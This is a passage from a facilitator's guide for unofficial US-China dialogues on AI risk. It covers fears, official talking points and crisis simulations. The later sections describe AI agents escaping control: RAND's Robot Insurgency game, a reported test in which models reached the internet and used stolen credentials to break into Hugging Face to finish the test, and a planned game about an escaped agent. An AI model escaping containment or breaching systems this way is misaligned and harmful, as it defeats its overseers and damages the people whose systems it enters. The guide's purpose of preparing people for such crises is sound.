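| United States | AI systems escape human control | Amodei, NPR | Physical safety |
| United States | Attackers exploit weaknesses in computer systems | NPR | Security |
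| United States | China takes the lead in AI | ABC News | Security |
| China | Other countries hold it back by restricting technology | NPR, China Daily | Autonomy |
| China | Generated rumours threaten the political system | China Daily | Security of the political order |
| China | Attackers use AI against critical infrastructure | China Daily, 金融界 | Security |
| China | The United States alone sets the rules | *China-US launch AI dialogue* | Recognition, autonomy |

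Both sides share one fear. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a technological chokepoint over it.

Suppose Chinese and American scientists apply the procedure to these fears. An American might begin, "You're worried that the safety rules will be unfair." A Chinese participant could answer that this is too vague, and that their worry is that China would slow down while American companies kept the better chips, making the gap permanent. The American tries again, including the chips and the permanent gap, and the Chinese side accepts this version.

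A Chinese participant might then say, "You're afraid that we will overtake you." The Americans could reply that they are, but that they also fear their own systems will do things nobody ordered, and that competition with China leaves too little time to check them. If the Chinese side includes this in its second attempt, it can accept the safety argument and still believe that America wants to win.

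The group can then ask what would ease each fear. For the American fear of losing control, Xiao and Cai have already suggested exchanges on how to test models and a way to report AI incidents. For the Chinese fear of a permanent gap, the participants might consider a slowdown with a fixed end date, or a rule that governments can't use safety reports to tighten chip controls. These last two measures are inferences, and American officials might refuse both. The Chinese side could also ask whether American companies would accept limits first. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. An American law that took effect before China signed anything would partly answer that question.

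The fear about political stability is harder to address. Chinese scientists may not want to discuss it in front of foreigners, and many Americans would not want to protect a government from criticism. The Americans can still restate the fear accurately without promising to help. They might also accept a narrower measure, such as a commitment by both governments never to impersonate the other's leaders or forge its military orders during a crisis.

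### When a solution comes close

People may become more afraid just as the group starts to make progress. In *Disarming identities*, Müller-Klestil (2009) argues that the possibility of resolving the Israeli-Palestinian conflict seems to trigger fears of annihilation. Kelman gave him access to notes from workshops between Israelis and Palestinians. Müller-Klestil analyses how participants used their national identities and lists the needs and fears from workshops in 1984, 1992, 1993 and 1999.

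His explanation is that people invest their identity in a long conflict. What the enemy did to them becomes part of what it means to belong to the group, so peace can seem to threaten the group itself. The notes include only what the note-takers thought worth recording. Müller-Klestil also developed the theory while analyzing the notes, so they cannot serve as an independent test of it.

The rivalry over AI does not threaten either nation's identity in this way, but a detailed proposal can still frighten people. An agreement to warn each other about accidents sounds harmless until someone asks which ministry would receive the warning and what it would do next. Once the group has a detailed option, the facilitator should return to the list of fears and ask whether the option has created any new ones. Someone who suddenly becomes less flexible at this point may be reacting to a new fear rather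 than acting in bad faith. The caucus on the second evening is a good time to find out.

### Fears that the other side can use

Participants who disclose a fear can also give the other side useful intelligence. If a Chinese engineer says which missing component would delay a laboratory most, American officials could learn where to tighten their restrictions. An American who admits that a company could not detect the theft of a model gives a potential thief valuable information. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates part of Chen's article and links to earlier warnings from the same ministry about foreign intelligence agencies that approach Chinese experts abroad. A Chinese participant who has read such warnings may reasonably wonder who else will hear what they say in the workshop.

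Promising confidentiality does not solve this, because the people in the room are the ones who might use the information. The facilitator can reduce the risk in other ways:

- Begin with published fears, such as Chen's and Amodei's, and ask participants which of them they share.
- Ask about consequences and not about weak points. "We fear an attack on hospitals" is enough, and nobody needs to hear which software the hospitals run.
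- Let the sides take turns, one fear at a time and in similar detail, so that neither reveals much more than the other.
- Allow anyone to decline a question without giving a reason.
- Never repeat in plenary a fear that someone mentioned in a caucus, unless that side has agreed.

These precautions also make the discussion less informative, and some fears will stay too general for anyone to propose a remedy. They are still worth taking, because a participant who gets into trouble at home will not come back, and colleagues may stay away too.

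Participants can also exaggerate a fear to win a concession. Asking what would reduce the fear is a rough test. Someone who is really afraid can often think of several things that would help, while someone using the fear as leverage tends to repeat the original demand. The test can fail because meeting that demand may be the only thing that would remove a genuine fear.

### Fears that are justified

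Some fears rest on an accurate view of the other side. Amodei wrote that pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese participant who fears that the plan would preserve the American lead has therefore read it correctly. A facilitator who treated this fear as a misunderstanding would be wrong and would insult the participant.

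The safety concerns may still be sincere. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors or for China, which is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. As evidence on the other side, Global Times notes that the same companies are still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. But people can both fear a technology and want to lead in it.

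The facilitator can ask the group to divide a fear into what both sides accept as true, what one side thinks is false, and what nobody in the room knows. Talking may correct the false part, and the unknown part may need research. To address the true part, one side would have to change what it does, which only a government or company can decide. The participants can still describe which changes would matter most and what each side might want in return.

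Accurate knowledge can also make people more alarmed. In Cowhig's translation, Chen describes AI as a new arena for strategic rivalry and quotes President Xi's instruction to keep the initiative in developing it. An American who had assumed China would eventually agree to slow down might be more worried after reading this. A Chinese scientist might react the same way to Trump's remark about winning.

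Some of this alarm is useful, because people who underestimate a rival's determination can make dangerous mistakes. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist, told NPR that unofficial talks serve as a road map of how each side might react in different situations. Knowing this helps a government avoid provoking its rival by accident, but it also helps a government that wants to apply pressure.

A facilitator can at least make sure that the first day doesn't end just after participants have heard the worst fears. The two-and-a-half-day timetable leaves the summaries until the second morning, so before dinner on the first day it would be wise to have each side restate one fear and suggest something that might reduce it. The facilitator should then speak privately with a few people from each delegation. If they have started to describe the other side's fears as weaknesses to exploit, the next morning's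 session should deal only with published fears.

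## Moving participants beyond official talking points

Starting with published fears protects participants, but they may then spend two days repeating what is already in print. Most unofficial talks between rivals begin with many talking points, which are statements prepared in advance that repeat an official line, and some talks never get past them.

The best record of attempts to get beyond official talking points comes from talks on nuclear weapons that Americans and Chinese held once or twice a year from 2004 to 2019. The fullest account is *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020). David Santoro helped organise the talks for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and Robert Gromoll, a retired State Department official, attended many of them.

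### Why experts recite the official line

Some participants recite official positions to protect themselves at home. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, reports that Chinese participants described regular coordination sessions before the meetings. Colleagues who attended such a session will notice if someone departs from what the group agreed. The Americans had constraints too, since officials in Washington had a say beforehand in "US messaging priorities".

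Others are unsure what the other side will do with an unguarded remark. They can predict the consequences of an official phrase, but a personal opinion might turn up in a foreign newspaper or in a foreign government's next demand.

Participants may also repeat official talking points because they don't know enough to say anything else. Roberts (2020), a former Pentagon official, recalls in *Taking Stock* that when the talks began, China's experts knew little about the military issues between the two countries or the vocabulary for discussing them. He also found that American thinking about China often seemed "underdeveloped". Similarly, an AI researcher who has never seen an incident report knows too little to discuss how her government would handle an incident.

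Some people repeat the official line because they agree with it. Facilitators easily forget this, because their work encourages them to look for unstated views. A Chinese engineer who calls American chip restrictions unfair probably thinks they are unfair, and it would be insulting to ask him what he really thinks.

| Cause | What the facilitator may notice | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Protection at home | The speaker says more when certain colleagues are absent | A smaller audience, anonymous answers, or another subject |
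| Uncertainty about the other side | The speaker opens up after someone opposite has taken a similar risk | Ask the other side to go first, and invite the same people again |
| Lack of knowledge | The speaker cannot give details, even in private | A briefing, or a participant who knows the subject |
| Agreement with the line | The speaker offers personal reasons and answers objections | Accept the disagreement and examine the reasons |

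An easy first test is to ask, "Could you give us an example?" Someone who believes the talking point can usually give one from experience. Someone who looks at the delegation leader before answering is probably worried about permission, and someone who repeats the talking point may know nothing beyond it. These signs aren't conclusive, because a good diplomat can give reasons and examples for a policy he privately dislikes, and one person may have several motives at once.

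### What loosened in the nuclear talks

The US Defense Department spent about $5 million on 22 meetings between Chinese and American participants, or roughly $230,000 each. In the early rounds, according to Santoro and Gromoll, the Chinese participants arrived with "stilted, pre-cooked talking points", especially about Taiwan. The regular participants needed three to five years to trust one another enough to skip such statements or hurry through them. The Chinese then began to mention that Beijing was reviewing or debating a subject. From the late 2000s they also disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Roberts writes that in 2008 China's internal debate about its promise never to use nuclear weapons first "erupted in front of us".

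Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away at first, then sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually moved to the table and presented papers.

The Americans also went beyond their official position. Chinese participants kept asking whether the United States accepted that China could retaliate after a nuclear attack, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability. Senior Americans conceded that this was already an "objective fact". The official answer didn't change, but they explained to the Chinese why no president could acknowledge mutual vulnerability to Congress, or to allies such as Japan that rely on American nuclear protection.

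One exchange exposed a dangerous assumption that a prepared statement would probably never have revealed. Some Chinese participants argued that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it, because American forces depend on satellites and would have to back down. The Americans replied that such an attack could escalate the war and might even lead to a nuclear response. The Chinese participants seemed incredulous, and both sides began to study the problem more seriously.

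On other subjects, participants kept to official positions. Each side stated its position on Taiwan and moved on. The Chinese participants would not discuss the size of their country's arsenal, and said official nuclear talks would begin "when the conditions are ripe" without saying what those conditions were. The Americans kept insisting that US missile defences did not threaten China, but the Chinese still did not believe them.

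Santoro and Gromoll credit the regular participants, the rule that everyone spoke in a private capacity and would not be quoted by name, conversations on the sidelines, small groups and simulations. These explanations are all plausible, but there is no similar dialogue without these features for comparison. In a chapter of the volume Roberts edited, Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, attributes the best years, from 2009, mainly to the political climate. Her explanation has some support, because the talks became more repetitive and senior Chinese participants stopped coming as relations worsened, although the rules had not changed. Roberts adds that the group also kept returning to old subjects because newcomers needed to catch up.

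Even people who attended the dialogues disagree about how far the discussions moved beyond official positions. Santoro and Gromoll noticed more Chinese interest in arms control in 2016 than ever before. Roberts, describing the later years, says the Chinese arguments on arms control had not changed since the 1990s. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, also concludes that for a long time both sides mostly explained their positions and seldom looked for solutions, except occasionally in simulations. Facilitators therefore have to get participants to look for solutions, as well as to stop reciting talking points.

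### Seven years of talks on AI

Progress has been similarly uneven in the dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant Ryan Hass calls it "very jagged". He says nothing seemed to move at some meetings, and then the talks suddenly became more productive. His colleague David Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

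Santoro writes that the nuclear experts took several years to build trust "or, rather, 'rules of engagement'". Participants can speak freely without liking one another, but they need to know what others will do with a frank remark.

Hass's description is a good reason not to abandon a dialogue after one dull meeting. However, he doesn't say which meetings produced the sudden improvements or what caused them, and someone who expects an eventual breakthrough can excuse any number of failures. AI also moves too fast for researchers to wait three to five years for people to relax. They should keep bringing the same people back, but they also need techniques that work among people who barely know each other.

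### Getting the official positions over with

The simplest technique is to give the official positions their own short slot. The facilitator can say, "One person from each side has five minutes to state the government's position. We'll write the main points on the wall, and after that nobody needs to repeat them." With consecutive interpretation this takes 20 minutes. Nobody replies, so the round does not turn into a debate. Both speakers can truthfully report at home that they stated the position.

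The nuclear group developed much the same practice by habit when it discussed Taiwan. If someone later returns to the official position, the facilitator can point to the wall and ask, "That's the second point. What would you add to it?" The facilitator should reopen the round if something serious, such as new sanctions, happens during the meeting, because participants may then need their colleagues to hear them object.

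If the sides exchange written positions before they meet, these can serve the same purpose. At the first nuclear meetings, participants presented formal papers and then took questions, which left less time for discussion. It is better to allow no presentations, and the facilitator can begin, "We've all read the papers. Which sentence in the other side's paper would you most like them to explain?" Officials may well have approved every word of a paper, but its author still has to answer questions about it.

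### Questions that need a fresh answer

It is often easiest to start by asking, "Where do experts in your own country disagree about this?" Participants can then describe an argument without saying which side they are on. After a 2011 meeting in Hawaii, the American organisers reported that the Chinese participants had spoken far more about their internal debates than at any earlier round. Americans should answer first, since they can criticise their government at less risk. Wheeler cautions that nobody can tell how closely the disagreements in the room match the real debate in Beijing, so listeners should treat them as clues.

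Asking participants "What evidence would change your view?" is more demanding. Suppose a Chinese participant says that Washington would use reports of AI accidents to tighten its chip restrictions. If he answers that a law forbidding this would reassure him, the group can work on that idea. If he says that no evidence could change his mind, he may hold the view very firmly, or he may not be allowed to depart from it. Everyone should write down an answer before anyone speaks, or each delegation will adopt the first answer a senior member gives.

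Hypothetical cases let people reason without committing their governments. The nuclear group found that it could talk more freely about invented countries, or about India and Pakistan. In an AI dialogue, the facilitator might say, "Country A finds that an AI agent from a company in Country B has broken into its hospital computers. What should A ask B first?" The case should leave out any real country that participants have to be careful about. In one exercise, the Americans asked what China would do if the North Korean regime collapsed, and the Chinese team answered by asking what the United States would recommend. They later explained in private that Beijing would have problems if North Korea learned of the discussion.

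It also helps to give all participants the same technical subject to discuss. When the United States planned to place THAAD, a missile defence system, in South Korea, China turned down an official technical briefing, but Chinese participants heard one at the unofficial talks. They asked whether the system could quickly be turned to face another direction, how many batteries South Korea needed, and how THAAD would work with South Korea's own defences. They still didn't believe the system was harmless, but their questions showed the Americans exactly what worried them.

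An AI group could discuss a single test result, such as a model succeeding in 12 of 20 simulated break-ins. The facilitator can ask, "What would you want to know before you believed this number?" Participants might ask how many attempts the model had at each break-in, or whether a person helped it. Scientists find this kind of talk natural. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control expert whom Wheeler quotes, recalls that Chinese nuclear scientists at first joined international discussions only on technical topics, using graphs and formulas, and gained the confidence to discuss policy from there.

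### Answers without an audience

Participants who fear how their colleagues will react may write what they will not say aloud. The facilitator can usefully ask for written answers to the question "Which subject have we avoided today?" But a handwritten answer in Chinese comes from the Chinese side, and others may recognise the handwriting, so tick boxes are safer. The facilitator can list six subjects in both languages, ask everyone to mark the one that most needs discussion, count the marks and destroy the slips in front of the group.

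The facilitator should report only the combined result, because separate results for each side could reveal how its members had answered.

People can explain themselves more fully when they talk in pairs outside the session. Santoro and Gromoll call the private conversations at the nuclear talks "all-important". The facilitator can send everyone out to walk in pairs at the same time, so that nobody stands out by talking to a foreigner, and say, "Take half an hour, and tell each other one thing the group misunderstood this morning." Anyone who would rather not be alone with someone from the other side can join another pair. What people say on these walks should stay private unless the person who said it raises it in the meeting.

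Some pairs will need an interpreter, and Wheeler notes that organisers normally don't provide one for meals and side conversations.

### Fresh ideas that a government has approved

A remark that sounds spontaneous may be an authorised test of the other side's reaction. Roberts lists "floating a few trial balloons" among the American side's achievements in the nuclear talks, and Sarah Beran told NPR that US officials used unofficial meetings this way. Possible signs include a senior speaker who is unusually precise, a colleague who uses the same phrase at dinner, or a speaker who cares more about how the other government would react than about whether the idea would work.

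When a participant suggests something beyond the official position, the group can discuss the idea on its merits, and someone can ask, "What would have to happen for this to go further?" An authorised speaker can take that question home, and someone who was only thinking aloud can answer it without embarrassment. Asking "Is this official?" is a mistake, because the speaker will almost certainly have to say no.

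Listeners who mistake a personal thought for an offer may get the speaker into trouble, and those who make the opposite mistake may miss a rare opening. They should therefore record the exact words and report them to their own government as something a participant said, without guessing at who approved them.

### Talking points that carry information

Participants who have learned to dislike talking points may stop listening to them and miss changes in the wording. For example, China has changed its stated conditions for joining nuclear arms control several times. In 1982 Beijing said it would join after the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988 it wanted further "drastic reductions". In 1995 it asked for cuts "far beyond" those under negotiation, as well as an end to missile defences. Later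 it said only that conditions had to be ripe. Each statement amounted to "not yet", but others could no longer measure whether the condition had been met. In 2016, Chinese participants said that the military was working out how far the American and Russian arsenals would have to fall, which suggested that China might again name a number.

A familiar complaint can also contain a new detail. The Chinese had objected to American missile defences for years, but Wheeler reports that most of the Americans understood one part of the objection only after a series of Chinese presentations. China was worried about advanced interceptors on ships near the American coast. The Americans had not considered this because they did not normally expect to station such ships there.

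Coordinated talking points can be informative. At a meeting of academics in Beijing in autumn 2019, the Chinese participants made what Santoro and Gromoll call "concerted and coordinated comments" that American military activity could lead China to change the size of its nuclear forces. In June 2021, analysts reported that China was building more than 100 new missile silos. Outsiders can't know whether the speakers had been told about such plans, but anyone who dismissed their comments as scripted ignored a fairly clear warning.

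The same words can also mean more from one speaker than from another. Edelman says Americans have complained for decades that technology moves faster than government, a complaint he calls "kind of a cliché", but he thinks it is important that people in Beijing now say the same about their own government. Jack Shanahan, the retired US Air Force general, told NPR that for the first time he was hearing Chinese participants acknowledge that they were behind in some areas of AI and say that the subject was too important not to discuss.

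To catch such changes, a note-taker can record the phrases each side uses on recurring subjects, in the original language and without speakers' names, and compare them with those from the last meeting. A bilingual colleague should check any difference, because a new interpreter may have caused it. If the change seems real, someone can ask about it privately: "Last year you said 'never', and today you said 'not now'. Should we read anything into that?"

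### When to stop pressing

Both sides in the nuclear talks noted that taking part carried professional and sometimes personal risks, some of which came from the other side's government. Yao writes that several Chinese participants were harassed at American airports, which made them less keen to return.

Pressing for a clear answer can also produce a worse one. When a group of younger American experts visited Beijing in 2012, one Chinese participant advised them not to push China to clarify its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because they might not like what they heard. An ambiguous promise can leave room for restraint, and a government that has to spell out its exceptions may find them hard to withdraw. Demands for openness also helped prevent formal nuclear talks, which the Americans wanted. Chinese officials resisted the talks partly because they expected pressure to reveal more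 about their forces.

If someone repeats the same sentence after two differently worded questions, the facilitator should just say "We can leave that there" and move on. Nobody should have to contradict a superior in public. The chair should not thank people for their frankness, because this shows their colleagues who has been frank. If someone who has said too much returns to the official line an hour later, the others should let it pass, even if it is irritating.

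### Signs that the talk has moved

Friendliness is a poor guide, since people can joke together all evening and recite again in the morning. A dramatic admission is not much better, because a government may have approved it. It is more telling when:

- a follow-up question makes sense only if the person asking it listened to the last answer, as with the questions about THAAD;
- members of one side disagree about something specific, and carry on after a senior colleague has spoken;
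- someone explains why their own government cannot accept an idea, and what might make it acceptable;
- a participant withdraws or narrows a claim after hearing a fact from the other side;
- the next meeting starts from where the last one stopped.

The nuclear talks often failed the last of these tests. Lewis Dunn, a former US arms control official who attended many rounds, writes in the Roberts volume that the group kept returning to the same issues and complaints and did not build on what it had already agreed. Santoro recommends that co-chairs keep tight control of the discussion and that American and Chinese experts write studies together, so that they have to look for answers as well as describe the problem. As a smaller step, the co-chairs could agree, before everyone leaves, on a one-page list of open questions and who will work on each. They could then open the next meeting with that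 page, and newcomers could read it beforehand.

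## Running crisis simulations and role-play games

American and Chinese nuclear experts seldom looked for solutions together, and when they did it was usually during a simulation. In an ordinary discussion, someone can end the matter by saying that the relevant authorities would study it. That is harder to do in a game when, for example, hospital computers are still failing and another team is waiting for an answer.

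### Three formats

Organisers use the words "game", "exercise" and "simulation" loosely. The formats differ in what the players decide and in who judges the results.

| Format | What the players decide | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | What they would do or advise as a scenario unfolds | Usually nobody during play; the group reviews its choices afterwards |
| Strategic role-play game | What their team does to another team, which can respond | The other team, through its response, and a control team that works out physical effects |
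| Scenario-writing exercise | Which events happen, and why | The group, which asks whether the story is plausible |

In an interview with the Hoover Institution, the wargame designer Jacquelyn Schneider lists four features of a wargame: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. In many tabletop exercises, players' choices have few real consequences because the designers write the next stage in advance and use it whatever the players decide.

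Scenario writing is the gentlest format because participants don't have to act against each other. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day session in spring 2025, where people from Canadian government, universities and business worked on scenarios, partly in breakout groups. Scenario writing would suit American and Chinese scientists who have just met. A tabletop exercise can put them all on one imaginary committee that advises both governments. A role-play game is the riskiest of the three formats, but it is the only one in which players learn how a real opponent interprets their actions.

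### What role-play adds to expert judgement

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested whether acting out a conflict predicts its outcome better than thinking about it. Green described real conflicts and gave people a list of possible decisions. Some people picked the most likely decision using unaided judgement, while game theorists used their expertise. In simulated interaction, people played the opposing parties and dealt with each other, and the decision they reached was the forecast.

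*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reported the first experiment, which covered six conflicts and included 99 forecasts by 21 game theorists. Their forecasts were more accurate than unaided judgement but less accurate than role-play. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research, and found that the game theorists no longer did better than unaided judgement.

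| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Simulated interaction | 105 | 62% |

The game theorists were right about as often as someone guessing at random among three options would be. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a fourth method, structured analogies, in which forecasters compare the conflict with similar past ones. These forecasts were right 45% of the time. Expertise did not appear to affect accuracy, although the experts Green asked had expected experts to beat students with every method.

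In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) reviewed the first experiment and concluded that its biases favoured game theory, so role-play's true advantage was probably larger than Green had reported.

This is good evidence that interaction adds something people can't easily work out alone, but weaker evidence about any particular crisis. The 105 forecasts cover only eight conflicts, and the players had a list that included the real outcome. Nobody can write such a list for a crisis over an escaped AI agent. Even under Green's conditions, role-play was wrong 38% of the time.

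Researchers therefore tend to use wargames for purposes other than prediction. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend them for studying rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe. In slides for ISODARCO (2024), an Italian school on arms control, the political scientist Andrew Reddie notes that wargames capture strategic interaction, which surveys miss. His open questions include how far the artificial setting changes behaviour and whether senior officials play differently from other people.

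### Games about AI

Intelligence Rising, one of the earlier AI games, began in 2018 as a free-form scenario exercise and became a more structured tabletop exercise in 2019. Players played states such as China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. The three lead facilitators later drew lessons from the games they had run between September 2020 and July 2024, with an independent party questioning them. Those lessons are now mainly of historical interest, because the games predate the AI agents that players would need to think about today. They also come from the facilitators' memories, which are less reliable than a record of players' choices.

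RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest series since. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of the RAND team, it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players for each two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now counts hundreds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

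*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail Robot Insurgency, the scenario closest to the concerns of US-China talks. Players act as the senior officials who advise the US president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in game time, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack and are still spreading around the world.

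In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that a government could hardly do both. In the second turn, all four groups said a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help.

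RAND has published results from several other exercises. A second report called *Infinite Potential*, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), describes Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. A third report with that title, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), covers Viral Uplift, a scenario about a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), describes exercises for officials in three countries in which criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

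| Exercise | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | 4 runs, 50 players | The response turned on who had caused the attack |
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | 6 runs | Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up US work or counter China's; those who worried about safety were readier to seek an understanding with China |
| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | 10 runs, 119 players | Proposals included better biological surveillance and early warning |
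| Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir and colleagues) | 3 runs, 15–20 senior officials each | Without agreed thresholds, players spent time debating what they were facing |

The groups' unanimous wish for a channel to Beijing partly reflects the game's design. RAND had just told the players that China was not behind the attack and that the danger was global. The designers also made small changes between runs. Even if they chose at random between two options, four groups would all agree 12.5% of the time (2 × ½⁴). Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in the last run.

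More importantly for a workshop, nobody played China. The American players could decide to call Beijing, but there was no Chinese team to suspect a trick or refuse the call.

### What Americans and Chinese have played together

Very little is public about games in which both countries took part, and most of it comes from American organisers.

The best-known examples are two cyber games from 2011. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and a Beijing think tank, the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, held one in Beijing in June and the other in Washington in December. Jim Lewis of CSIS, who brokered them, told The Guardian (2012) that officials "start out as observers and become participants". Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012) reports that the games were meant to prevent sudden military escalation and the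 organisers had planned another session for May 2012.

In the first game, each side described what it would do if a sophisticated computer virus attacked it. In the second, each described how it would react if it knew the other side had launched the attack. According to The Blaze's *Learn About the Hypothetical War Games* (2012), Lewis said the first game went well and the second "not so well". He attributed much of the difficulty to Chinese distrust and a sense of unfair treatment. The games' design may have mattered just as much. Both sides were victims in the first game, but in the second each had to describe how it would punish the other, which is hard to do without making a threat.

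In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, an unnamed former senior US official describes a later role-play between "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", in which one country's AI weapon hits a plane and kills the other's pilot. That country tried to show that its algorithm had made a mistake and that it had not intended to kill anyone, but the participants quickly realised that nobody would believe this in a tense relationship. The official calls this a "big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss general principles, and says that the group went on to draft standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents.

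This account of how a game can change an agenda is plausible, but it comes from one American participant, who also says the exercise was partly designed to prove this point. The article includes no Chinese player's account, and the official doesn't say how many people played.

Chinese experts have also discussed scenarios with Europeans. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, summarises four meetings held in 2024 and 2025. The participants considered a military AI system that misidentifies a civilian ship, and AI weapons used in a land conflict. These were closer to case discussions than to games. The summary lists the risks participants identified, such as the lack of agreed ways to communicate after an incident, but does not report what any of them chose to do.

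The long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has published more than any of these. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds and list project reports and terminology studies among the results, but no report of a game. For the games that did take place, outsiders have no scenario text or record of moves to examine, so they can't tell whether the Chinese and American players drew the same lesson.

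### Preparing a game both sides will accept

The organisers need to prepare six things, and the last one deserves as much care as the first.

1. **Purpose.** The co-chairs agree on one sentence, such as "find out what each government would need to hear in the first day after an AI accident". A purpose like "find out when China would retaliate" will end the game before it begins.
2. **Scenario.** One writer from each side drafts it with a technical adviser, and either writer can strike out a fact. Since both writers know what is coming, they join the control team and don't play.
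3. **Roles.** Players can represent their own side, sit in mixed teams, or take the part of the other side.
4. **Injects.** An inject is a new piece of information given to players during the game. The writers prepare two versions of the important ones, so that players' earlier choices can make a difference.
5. **Moves.** Teams sit in separate rooms and write down their decisions. The control team carries messages and works out physical effects, such as whether a hospital's computers recover. It should not invent the other team's reaction.
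6. **Debrief.** Everyone leaves their roles and examines why the game went as it did.

Players who represent their own governments give the most realistic information about those governments' constraints, but they are also tempted to recite policy. Mixing nationalities within teams makes it harder to treat the game as a contest between nations. An American and a Chinese player on the same team have to agree on a decision, and each will notice when something obvious to the other is not obvious to them.

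Role reversal, in which each side plays the other to learn its view, can produce caricature. An American who plays a Chinese minister as a ruthless schemer may offend the Chinese participants and learn nothing. At Fermeda, two of the three national groups could not switch perspective even when they only had to list their neighbours' grievances. Green found that people can play unfamiliar roles usefully, but he did not ask rivals to impersonate each other.

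A short role reversal is safer than having players portray people from another country. After making its own decision, each team spends five minutes writing down what it expects the other team to do and why. The control team later shows players each prediction beside the real decision, so they can see where they misjudged each other.

A language model would be a poor substitute for a missing player in a workshop, even if it behaved exactly like a human, because the participants are there to learn about one another. People disagreed about how closely such models behave like humans, so *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared them with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis.

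### An escaped agent and twelve players

Suppose six American and six Chinese experts want to know how their governments would handle an AI agent developed by a company in one country that has broken into systems in the other. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts a real break-in by AI models, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test of their cyber skills, the models found a way onto the internet and used stolen credentials and previously unknown weaknesses to break into Hugging Face, a popular online AI community, so they could complete the test.

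The game uses two invented states. A company in Country A developed the agent, and Country B owns the systems it entered. Each country's team has three American and three Chinese players, so neither nationality alone plays the state at fault. Four players on each team play senior officials. The other two run the company on Team A and the national cyber defence centre on Team B.

Players will still be tempted to decide that Country A "is" the United States. To check for this, the writers can ask a few colleagues which real country each state in the draft resembles. If the colleagues all give the same answer, the writers should mix the details, for example by giving Country A both private AI companies and a state-owned internet provider.

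| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00–9:20 | Briefing on roles and rules; each player privately writes down how they think such an incident should go |
| 9:20–10:05 | Move 1: six hours after Country B notices the intrusion |
| 10:05–10:50 | Move 2: the next day |
| 10:50–11:10 | Break for players; the control team works out the effects of their decisions |
| 11:10–11:55 | Move 3: three days later |
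| 11:55–12:05 | Private questionnaires |
| 12:05–13:05 | Lunch, out of role |
| 13:05–14:35 | Debrief |

Each 45-minute move has five minutes for reading, 25 for discussion, five for filling in a decision form and ten for exchanging messages with the other team. With simultaneous interpretation, the six players on a team get about four minutes each to speak during the discussion. Consecutive interpretation would cut that to about two minutes, so simultaneous interpretation is worth the cost of four interpreters, two for each room.

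On the decision form, the team writes what it has decided, which option it nearly chose, how likely it thinks it is that the intrusion was deliberate, and what it expects the other team to do.

| Move | Team | What it knows | What it must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The company's agent reached the internet during a test nine hours ago. The company has stopped one copy and doesn't know whether others exist | Whether to warn Country B now, with so little information |
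| 1 | B | An unusually fast intruder is in the booking systems of 14 hospitals. Some of the traffic comes from Country A | Whether to disconnect the hospitals, and whether to contact Country A |
| 2 | A | Another copy is running on servers in Country B. Logs that could show it was an accident would also reveal how the company tests its models | What help and evidence to offer |
| 2 | B | A patient has died after an ambulance was sent to a more distant hospital. The security service thinks the intrusion was probably deliberate | Whether to accept help, and whether to retaliate |
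| 3 | A | An engineer had loosened a restriction to speed up the test. Country B doesn't know this | Whether to admit it, and whom to let inspect the company |
| 3 | B | The agent copied plans of the electricity grid. Nobody can show whether it sent them anywhere | What kind of review to demand, and what would be enough to end the crisis |

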